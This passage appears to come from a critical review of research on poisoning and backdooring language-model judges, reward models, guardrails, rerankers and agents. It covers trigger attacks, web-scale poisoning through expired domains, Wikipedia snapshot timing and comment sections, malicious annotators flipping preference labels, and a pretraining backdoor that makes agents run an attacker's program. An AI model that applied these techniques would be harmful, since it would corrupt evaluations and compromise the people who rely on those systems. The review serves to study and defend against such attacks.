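| Access | Trigger | Attacker preferred, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
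|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rare word | 18.8% → 31.2% | 78.8% → 65.0% |
| Minimal | Style | 26.2% → 7.5% | 76.3% → 48.8% |
| Minimal | Syntax | 21.2% → 7.5% | 77.5% → 53.8% |
| Partial | Rare word | 27.5% → 25.0% | 78.8% → 43.8% |
| Partial | Style | 23.8% → 7.5% | 76.3% → 42.5% |
| Partial | Syntax | 18.8% → 6.3% | 77.5% → 46.2% |
| Full | Rare word | 22.5% → 95.0% | 78.8% → 53.8% |
| Full | Style | 21.2% → 10.0% | 76.3% → 46.2% |
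| Full | Syntax | 21.2% → 6.3% | 77.5% → 45.0% |

Only the rare word under full access worked strongly. The rare word also gained 12.5 points under minimal access, but the other seven attacks left the attacker's candidate worse off than before. Success did not rise steadily with access. The average final rate was 15.4% under minimal access, 12.9% under partial and 37.1% under full, and the rare word accounts for nearly all of the last figure. Tong and colleagues put the rare-word rows in the main text and the style and syntax rows in an appendix, so a reader who skips the appendix will overestimate how vulnerable pairwise judges are.

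None of these attacks was subtle. Random guessing would match the reference choice about half the time, and six of the nine poisoned judges did worse than that on untriggered answers. Even the successful attack lowered clean accuracy by 25 points, though Tong and colleagues call the drop slight. A developer who tested that judge on a few dozen ordinary pairs would have good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing about the trigger.

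### Other judges and other parts of the prompt

The rare-word attack with full access also worked on five-point judges built from two other base models. The share of fives rose from 0% to 90.0% for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and from 1.25% to 78.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Clean accuracy did not change in either case, but it was already low, at 27.5% for Qwen and 36.25% for Llama. All three base models have seven or eight billion weights, so the experiments give no direct evidence about the much larger models that often serve as judges.

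In most experiments the trigger was in the answer, but a judge also reads the instruction and the rubric. With full access and the rare word, the team tried each in turn:

| Where the trigger was | Average score, before → after | Share of fives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% |
| Rubric | 1.48 → 4.44 | 0% → 67.5% |
| Instruction | 1.46 → 3.81 | 0% → 60.0% |

These results don't support Tong and colleagues' claim that instructions are "just as vulnerable" as answers, and they rank the instruction as the least vulnerable part in their own conference poster. A trigger in the instruction would also be harder for the attacker to activate. A candidate's owner controls its answers, while the instruction and the rubric normally come from whoever runs the evaluation. That person would have to include the trigger, which would then benefit every candidate unless it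 appeared only when the attacker's model was being scored.

### How much poison the attack needs

The best-known claim from this work is that poisoning 1% of the training data triples the attacker's score. That experiment assumed full access and used the rare-word trigger. Tong and colleagues did not test the minimal and partial attacks at 1%, so the result does not show that a website owner or an annotator could do the same. Al Masoud and colleagues repeat the 1% claim without stating that it assumes full access.

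An appendix gives the full results for five poison rates:

| Poison rate | Poisoned examples | Average score, before → after | Share of fives, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.03 → 4.54 | 2.5% → 76.3% | 45.0% → 22.5% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1.79 → 4.25 | 0% → 67.5% | 45.0% → 23.8% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.99 → 4.93 | 0% → 95.0% | 45.0% → 35.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.95 → 4.43 | 3.8% → 95.0% | 45.0% → 45.0% |
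| 20% | 20,000 | 2.04 → 4.95 | 0% → 97.5% | 45.0% → 27.5% |

A thousand examples were enough for a strong attack. Raising the poison rate above 5% made little difference, perhaps because the success rate had little room left to rise. The success rate was lower at 2% than at 1%, which is probably noise.

These figures don't match the main text, where the 1% attack raises the score from 1.4 to 4.6 and gets a five 81.2% of the time. In the appendix, the score slightly more than doubles instead of tripling, and the success rate is 76.3% (76.4% in the introduction). The discrepancy in clean accuracy matters more. Tong and colleagues describe a marginal drop of around 5%, but in the appendix clean accuracy halves, from 45.0% to 22.5%, which is close to random scoring. If the appendix is right, 1% poisoning produced a judge that favoured the attacker but was nearly useless for scoring ordinary answers,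 so the attack was effective but not stealthy.

The 10% row contains a plain error. If 95% of the scores are fives and the rest are all ones, the average is

$$0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 4.80,$$

and any higher scores among the remaining 5% would only raise it. An average of 4.43 is therefore impossible.

Tong and colleagues posted the preprint on 1 March 2025. The version they published at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, contains the same tables and the same conflicting figures for the 1% attack. On the poster, the success rate at 1% is "up to 80%". The effect is large in every source, but its exact size is unclear, as is how much the attack reduced clean accuracy.

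The two-part training objective that Tong and colleagues give averages the error over the poisoned examples separately from the error over the whole dataset. With 1,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, each poisoned example would therefore count about 100 times as much as a clean one. Someone who can only supply data cannot impose such a weighting. However, the team describes mixing the poisoned examples into the rest and fine-tuning as usual, which would weight every example equally. The stated objective is therefore probably a loose description, but anyone replicating the experiment would need to settle the point before relying on the result at a 1% poison rate.

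For pairwise judges, the rare word with full access reached 98.8% at a poison rate of 1%, three answers more than the 95.0% it reached at 10%.

### A guardrail and a reranker

In the guardrail case study, Tong and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-1B-Guard, and again poisoned 10% of the training data. The attack's success rate rose from about 45% to 83%. The unpoisoned guardrail had caught about 55% of the unsafe texts, and the attack got at least 69% of those past the poisoned one. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the backdoor was much better hidden than the ones in the pairwise judges.

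The size of this effect is also reported inconsistently. The results table gives 82.87%, the accompanying text 83.9%, and the abstract 89%. The conference version repeats all three, and Al Masoud and colleagues cite both 83.9% and 89% in different parts of their survey. The poster gives 82.87%, which is probably the figure to use because it is reported with a starting rate and is consistent with the reported difference of 37.84 points.

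The reranker was BERT-base-uncased, a much smaller and older language model than the judges. The team added the rare word to 20,000 of 200,000 training passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries and passages, then tested the model on 6,980 queries.

| Position of the triggered document | Healthy reranker | Poisoned reranker |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.687% | 96.9% |
| Top five | 3.13% | 98.0% |
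| Top ten | 6.81% | 98.5% |

This is some of the strongest evidence in the study. The test is almost 90 times larger than the one for the main judge, and the unpoisoned reranker put the triggered document first for only about 48 queries, compared with more than 6,700 after poisoning. Ordinary search quality, measured by mean reciprocal rank over the top ten positions, fell slightly, from 0.226 to 0.205, or about 9%. This metric averages $1/r$ across queries, where $r$ is the position of the first relevant document.

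Neither case study compares levels of access. Tong and colleagues don't state which permissions the attacker had, so the results show that these evaluators can learn a backdoor, but not how much access an attacker would need to plant one.

### Chatbot Arena

The claim about Chatbot Arena is an extrapolation. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses. Tong and colleagues write that the site had collected 240,000 questions and 90,000 votes, and that an attacker would need to poison only 2,400 questions and 900 votes to win 98.75% of an evaluator's preferences.

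The two smaller numbers are 1% of the totals. The 98.75% matches the pairwise experiment at a 1% poison rate, in which the judge preferred the attacker's answer 79 times out of 80. The team did not train a judge on Arena data or test an attack on the site. The site's ranking comes from human votes, so it has no trained judge to backdoor. The threat would be to a developer who trained a judge on the votes, and even then the estimate assumes full access. The attacker would have to choose which 900 votes to change and then change them, and an ordinary visitor to the site can do neither with other people's votes.

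## Web poisoning: writing text that may be collected for training

A web poisoner has minimal access. They can publish text but cannot control whether it is collected or what score it later gets. When Tong and colleagues simulated such an attacker, the poisoned judge gave a score of five to at most one of the attacker's 80 answers. But their simulation altered scored fine-tuning examples, and an attacker may be stronger than the term "minimal access" suggests when a model is pretrained on raw web pages.

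### How an outsider's text gets in

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter some of the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could do this.

One way to poison web data is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets published as lists of links. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive or raise copyright problems, so each user downloads the images separately. The new owner of a domain can serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset after the purchase. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of captioned images, for $60 a year. Researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no images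 from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot even after an editor reverts it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues could predict most copying times to within about half an hour, and estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison. They made no edits themselves, and expected that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

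Comment sections are a more general route, because they let people add text to pages they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment survives text extraction}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

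About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed on pages chosen at random from Common Crawl, a public web archive. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training corpus whose filters the team used.

The estimate leaves out moderators and spam filters because the team worked on saved copies of pages, not live sites. It also counts every page with a comment section, although only about 23% of such pages in their platform survey let visitors post without an account. But a real attacker wouldn't choose pages at random, and for a crawled page known to accept comments, the same figures give a chance of about 4%.

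Placing text in advertisements on other people's pages does not get it into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load.

There is little sign that anyone has seriously tried the expired-domain attack. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. The only match was a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. Their search covered only this route and ended in 2022, so it can't rule out other attempts.

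### Why correctly labelled poison teaches so little

Clean-label poisoning appeals to attackers because the answer they write deserves its score of five, so a person who inspects the example will find nothing wrong with the label.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that a standard backdoor attack on image classifiers largely fails when restricted to images that already belong to the target class. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one class. The classifier could recognise the images from their contents, so training did little to make it learn the trigger.

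The same reasoning applies to a judge. Suppose a partly trained judge gives probability $p$ to a score of five on an example labelled five. Its loss on that example is $-\ln p$. In a simple model where the trigger adds a fixed amount to the evidence for a five, each training step strengthens the trigger in proportion to $1-p$.

| Altered example | Judge's probability of a five | Loss | Push towards the trigger |
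|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer, honest five | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Poor answer, false five | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

About ten honest examples push the judge as hard as one false one. The gap widens during training because the judge gets better at recognising excellent answers. Once it gives them a five with probability 0.99, the push from each honest example is only 0.01. The owner of a weak candidate also needs the judge to learn that the trigger should outweigh bad quality, and honest examples don't teach this because they never pair the trigger with a poor answer.

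Turner and colleagues successfully solved this problem by making the images harder for a classifier to recognise while keeping the label believable to a person. If the model gives an honest example a probability of only 0.3, the push rises to 0.7. The clean-label image attack in *Narcissus* (2022) altered only 0.05% of the training set and required knowledge of only one class. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks still generally succeed less often, even with the extra poison they tend to need.

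Tong and colleagues used no such refinement, so their near-zero success rates apply only to the simplest form of the attack. It is hard to guess from attacks on images how much a refinement would help against a judge, because an attacker can make changes to an image that are too small for a person to see, while any change to a sentence is visible to a reader.

In the expired-domain attack, the attacker can't edit the labels, which are image captions, but can make them wrong by replacing the images. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model then misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases. In a separate test, the attack made an image safety filter mark a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

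That filter is an evaluator, and the attacker changed its output with only input access and some choice over which captions to exploit. The attack targeted particular pictures and planted no trigger that would work on others. It also works only if the dataset is a list of links, whereas datasets for training judges, such as Feedback Collection, usually contain the text itself.

### A web page can contain its own verdict

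In pretraining, where text has no separate label, a model that reads a page of words $w_1, \dots, w_T$ learns by lowering

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

so each word is in turn the thing to be predicted. If a page contains a question, two answers and a statement that the first answer is better, then the statement is part of what the model learns to produce. The page's author has written both the input and something very like a label. In pretraining, this attacker looks more like the malicious annotator than like someone with "inputs only", although they still can't choose which pages the developer keeps.

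*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such verdicts affect the finished model. The team pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), 0.1% of which were poisoned. In one attack, which used no trigger, the poisoned documents were mock conversations in which a user asked for a comparison, such as which of two printer brands was more reliable, and the assistant always favoured the attacker's choice. After fine-tuning on clean conversations and clean preference data, the models still gave the attacker's choice a measurably higher probability on new questions. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model output the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with false areas for both.

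Graf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with text of the kind people leave in comments. It favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. These are the results for their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged over three pairs of rivals:

| Share of training tokens poisoned | Prefers the attacker's choice, before fine-tuning | Prefers the attacker's choice, after clean fine-tuning |
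|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

One poisoned token in 100,000 shifted the pretrained model by 11 points, and clean fine-tuning then removed most of it. The remaining two or three points may be noise, since the team tested only 20 new questions for each pair. When the poison had no markers showing who was asking and who was answering, the largest model kept none of the preference. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it at the highest poison rate.

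These results conflict less with Zhang and colleagues' than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after fine-tuning, and used different models and fine-tuning data.

Both experiments resemble pairwise judging, because the model had to favour one of two options. But the options were named brands or facts rather than answers by rival candidates, and neither team trained its models to judge. A developer would normally fine-tune a judge on thousands of clean scored examples, and that training might remove a planted preference, as Graf and colleagues' fine-tuning mostly did.

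### How many documents a backdoor needs

To poison 0.1% of a trillion training tokens, an attacker must supply a billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on this rate.

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. In all, they trained 72 models, including variants with half or double the usual amount of data.

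The experiment measured success by giving each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote next. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled writing. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the number of poisoned documents predicted success far better than their share of the training data.

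The pattern held for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and for harmful behaviour planted during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a judge. They planted very simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, and giving high scores only to a particular candidate's answers is a more specific behaviour. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survived the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

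Graf and colleagues use the 250 figure to estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. The real number is probably higher, because Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and sat inside pages full of other text.

### A backdoor that survived clean fine-tuning

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more complex backdoor through all of training. They built agents that turn a user's request into computer commands. The attacker aimed to make the agent issue one particular command that would download and run the attacker's program.

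The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. All later training was clean. It consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences, and then reinforcement learning that rewarded correct commands on command-line tasks. The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string that someone would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

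The headline result is a success rate of about 92% for the largest model, and it depends on how the team counted. They gave the agent each of roughly 1,000 requests 32 times, and counted a request as a success if at least one of the 32 responses contained the attacker's command. They did not run the commands. The paper also reports how often a single response contained it:

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
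|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense for an agent, because the attacker gets many chances and a single bad command can take over a machine. Per-try rates are the better guide for a judge, because it usually scores each answer once and one inflated score among 80 hardly changes an average. The rare string, which most resembles the rare-word trigger that Tong and colleagues used, worked in fewer than one try in 50.

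Each figure is based on three training runs, and results varied widely between runs. For the largest model and the rare string, the 32-try rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

The file-path result also has a gap in its controls. Models trained without poison never issued the command, so the poison was clearly responsible, and the poisoned models almost never issued it on unrelated tasks. But the test requests for this trigger asked the agent to set up software, a task where downloading and running a program is natural. The team doesn't describe a test with the same setup requests and a different path, so it's unclear how much of the 92.7% was due to the company's name and how much to the kind of request.

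Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than mock conversations that acted it out (92.7% against 3.2% for the largest model and the file-path trigger). An attacker may therefore not need to imitate the format of the fine-tuning data, let alone control it, which bears on whether "inputs only" is a fair description of this attacker. Success also rose with model size, whereas the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models. The two teams planted different behaviours in different ways, and it is unclear which pattern would hold for a judge.

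The attack needed a lot of text. In this corpus, 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models output gibberish. When Hu and colleagues used the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% for the full amount in a comparable run.

Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured a judge's scores. No published experiment appears to have tested whether poisoned web text used in pretraining changes the scores a judge gives once its training is finished.

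### Defences for collected text

Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's commands before it runs. Checking outputs works less well for judges, because an undeserved score of five looks the same as a deserved one. Defenders of a judge therefore have more reason to concentrate on the training text.

**Fixed and hashed snapshots.** A dataset's maintainer can publish a hash for every item, which is a short code computed from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does. Users can then discard anything that has changed since the maintainer collected it, which stops the expired-domain attack completely. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six image datasets began to publish hashes, but three newer ones were released without them.

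A hash check rejects harmless changes as well as malicious ones. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded more than half of the images that were still available. Hashes also don't detect text that was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a malicious edit made at a random time. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold. Both estimates assume that moderators recognise the edit as malicious, and a well-written sentence with a planted preference might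 not look like vandalism.

**Source filtering.** The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments. They removed pages with their original comments at about the same rate, so they were discarding most pages of that kind rather than detecting poison. One planted comment that passed the quality check claimed that there is no gravity in Australia. The team suggests, but did not test, stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and flagging text that appears between one crawl and the next. Only the last of these might stop an attacker who owns the whole website.

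Hu and colleagues' results for the rare string are more encouraging than their argument that a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison. A filter that removed 99% of the 500,000 documents would leave 5,000, and the attack was already very weak with 50,000. They did not test the more dangerous file-path trigger at lower rates. The same filter would be less useful against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents, since the attacker could publish 25,000 and expect 250 to get through.

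**Rewriting.** Some developers already use language models to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to poison by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages:

| What the poison contained | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters as an answer | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
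| A trigger string in a harmful request | 6.7% |
| A claim that one thing is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a good defence against odd-looking triggers and a poor one against plain verdicts, which a faithful paraphrase ought to keep.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested rewriting on fine-tuning data. The method gives the rewriting model some harmless examples similar to the text, to steer it towards safe wording. Across four models and five backdoor attacks, the average success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%, compared with 40.2% for rewriting without the examples. In a timing test on one model, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence. The attacks were meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, so the rewriting model had harmful content to look for, whereas poison aimed at a judge could consist entirely of polite, helpful answers.

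Rewriting also creates a problem specific to judges. Tong and colleagues object to paraphrasing what a judge reads, because style is part of what the judge should assess. The same objection applies to its scored training examples. If a rewriting model polishes a clumsy answer that a grader scored as a two, the judge learns that polished answers deserve twos. Rewriting is safer for raw pretraining text, which has no separate scores to make inaccurate, but an attacker can write the verdict into that text itself.

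## Malicious annotators: controlling the labels

A malicious annotator rates text for a developer and knowingly gives false scores or preferences to change what the model learns. Unlike a website owner, an annotator sets the score directly. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, also letting the attacker control the labels raised the attack's average success rate from 0.4% to 40.0%.

### Malicious, careless and dissenting raters

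A malicious rater picks a label for its effect on the model. The same label can come from a careless rater, who clicks without reading, or from a dissenting rater, who reads both answers and sincerely prefers the one that most people would reject.

Careless raters do much less damage than malicious ones, because their errors are spread across all kinds of answers. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, but raters press the wrong button 5% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores A above B by $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ points. The errors shrink A's lead, but they can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. A malicious rater can concentrate the same number of errors on one kind of example. If an unusual word appears only in that rater's examples, and the rater always marks the worse answer as better, the error rate is 100% for examples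 containing the word but stays low for the whole dataset.

Malicious annotators are hard to tell from those who honestly disagree with the majority. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, point out that preferences have no ground truth, so even reading every label isn't a reliable way to find the poisoned ones. They add that a drop of more than 10% in a reward model's test accuracy may not raise suspicion, because people disagree so much about preferences. A developer may also want to keep the dissenters' labels, since a judge that is supposed to reflect users' tastes should learn from unusual tastes too.

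Some annotators write text as well as label it. The hh-rlhf annotators wrote the prompts and rated the answers, so a malicious one could have put a trigger in the prompt. A rater who only receives finished pairs can't insert anything, but can exploit a feature already in the text, such as a company's name. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) suggests having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. An attacker would then need two accomplices who happen to work on the same item.

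*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes attackers who change the labels of existing pairs from those who add new pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) states the label-changer's problem formally. Let $x_i = 1$ if the attacker flips the preference in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for

$$\min_x \|x\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big\|\pi_{\hat\theta(x)} - \pi^\dagger\big\|_1 \le \varepsilon,$$

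which is the smallest number of flips that brings the trained model's behaviour, $\pi_{\hat\theta(x)}$, within $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour the attacker wants, $\pi^\dagger$. This attacker can flip any pair in the dataset. An ordinary rater can flip only the pairs that arrive on their own screen, so the formal problem describes someone closer to a quality checker with access to everyone's labels.

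### Why a false label teaches more than a true one

Take a reward model that sees only two features of an answer: whether it is good (1) or poor (0), and whether it contains a trigger (1) or not (0). It has already learned to value quality, and its score is

$$R = 2 \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{trigger},$$

with $b = 0$ because the trigger is new to it. The pairwise loss is again $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the score of the answer marked as better minus the score of the other. A training step changes each weight in proportion to $1-\sigma(m)$ times the difference in that feature between the two answers.

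| Answer marked as better | Other answer | Label | Loss | Push on the trigger's weight | Push on the quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | True | 0.13 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Good, with trigger | Poor | True | 0.13 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Poor, with trigger | Good | False | 2.13 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Poor | Good | False | 2.13 | 0 | −0.88 |

As with scored examples, a false label on a triggered answer teaches the model more about the trigger than a true one does, here about seven times as much. The model can't fit the false triggered pair until $b$ exceeds 2, when the trigger outweighs the difference between a good answer and a poor one. If $b$ reaches 4, the loss on that pair falls to 0.13, the same as on an honest pair, and the scores of untriggered answers remain unchanged.

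The last row shows what a careless rater produces. No value of $b$ helps the model fit it. The model could reduce its loss on that row only by giving quality less weight, which would make it do worse on the honest pairs. Careless errors therefore make a reward model less confident, while false labels that share a trigger give it a rule it can learn while still fitting the honest pairs almost as well.

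Real examples have thousands of features, so the evaluator might learn to associate a false label with something other than the trigger, such as the length of a poor answer. It learns the trigger if that is the only feature that the falsely labeled examples share and the correctly labeled ones lack.

When the trigger is in the prompt, both answers share it, so a fixed bonus for the trigger would raise both scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The model instead has to learn to reverse its usual preference when the trigger is present.

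### What false labels do to a reward model

Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that reward models learn such a rule easily. They simulated an annotator by altering the harmlessness portion of hh-rlhf, about 42,500 conversations. In a random share of them, they added a secret word to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. The annotator they had in mind therefore controls the prompt and the label but not the answers. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the less harmful answer the higher score. These are the results for the smaller model:

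| Poison rate | Accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy with trigger, random conversations poisoned | Accuracy with trigger, most harmful conversations poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | – |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 26.9% |

Poisoning only 212 conversations, 0.5% of the data, pushed the reward model's accuracy with the trigger below the 50% expected by chance. A model that reversed all its usual verdicts would score about 27%, and the reward model came close to that only when 5% of the data was poisoned. Accuracy without the trigger never dropped, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. It was much better hidden than the backdoors in most of the judges that Tong and colleagues poisoned.

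Picking the most harmful conversations to poison helped the attack at a 3% poisoning rate, hurt it at 0.5%, and made no difference at 5% or above. Picking them requires more access than an annotator has.

Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who can't change the text but can choose which preference labels to flip. Without using a trigger, the attacker tries to make the reward model promote or demote one particular answer. The researchers measured success as the share of other answers that scored below the target for promotion, or above it for demotion. To make the task hard, they tried to promote the answer that an unpoisoned reward model scored lowest.

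On a dataset of 30,000 pairs about chatbot safety, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, gave a success rate of 100% in both directions and barely changed accuracy on other pairs. Wu and colleagues explain that this dataset contains many identical or near-identical answers, so a few flips cover nearly everything that resembles the target. They ran the language-model experiment only once. In other settings, the attack had to flip a far larger share of the labels. Reaching 100% took 5% of the labels for product recommendations, and for two of three simulated robots, even 10% brought the success rate to only a little over 50%.

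The secret word in Rando and Tramèr's experiment corrupts verdicts on any conversation that contains it, while the 90 flipped labels in the other study move one answer up or down. The secret word is much more useful to a company that wants its candidate to win a benchmark, because it works on any answer that includes it.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

A poisoned reward model doesn't always produce a poisoned chatbot. Rando and Tramèr used their reward models to train chatbots with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model to earn higher rewards but penalises it for drifting too far from its starting point. They tested the chatbots on 224 prompts, with and without the secret word. The backdoor appeared only when the annotator had poisoned at least 5% of the data, ten times as much as it took to break the reward model. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attack covered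 a single topic or the PPO training ran twice as long.

The annotator has less influence at this stage because the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, which leaves the annotator nothing to label. The attack also relied on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO, the only way triggered prompts reached the chatbot. *RLHFPoison* (2023) similarly reports that reward-model poisoning lost some of its effect because the attacker couldn't reach the reinforcement-learning stage directly.

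An attack with a narrow target survives PPO better. After PPO with Wu and colleagues' poisoned reward model, the chatbot chose a randomly selected target answer 93% of the time at a 1% poison rate and 99% of the time at 5%, compared with under 1% without an attack.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found PPO more resistant than Rando and Tramèr had. They used the same portion of hh-rlhf and the same kind of attack, a phrase in the prompt plus swapped labels, on newer models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, the models almost never complied with harmful requests that contained the phrase. Poisoning only the earlier fine-tuning stage, in which the model learns from example answers, had no lasting effect either, because clean preference training suppressed it. Poisoning both stages worked on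 the larger models, but not on the smallest, even at 10%. The chart of combined rates is labelled as showing the smallest model, which must be a mistake if that model resisted the attack, but separate results for an 8-billion-parameter model show the same pattern.

This may not explain the earlier success at 5%. Rando and Tramèr also used their poisoned data in the fine-tuning stage, but they state that their attack works even when the fine-tuning data are clean. The two teams used different models, triggers and measures of success, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

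The near-zero result is weak evidence that the evaluator is safe, because Sanderson and colleagues measured what the finished chatbots did. A reward model can give triggered text badly wrong scores even if the chatbot never learns to exploit them. A developer who reused that reward model to rank candidates would be relying directly on the wrong scores.

Many developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes a barrier for the attacker. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests on the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs produced a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% produced 100%. *PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2025) found that larger models weren't always more resistant to poisoned preferences, and that the effect could spread to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data.

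DPO can also learn a preference without acting on it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of a set of preference pairs so that answers hostile to AI beat neutral ones whenever the subject came up. They checked which answer in each poisoned pair the trained model considered more probable, then asked it new questions about AI and read what it wrote:

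| Model | Ranks the hostile answer higher in poisoned training pairs, before → after | Writes hostile answers to new questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
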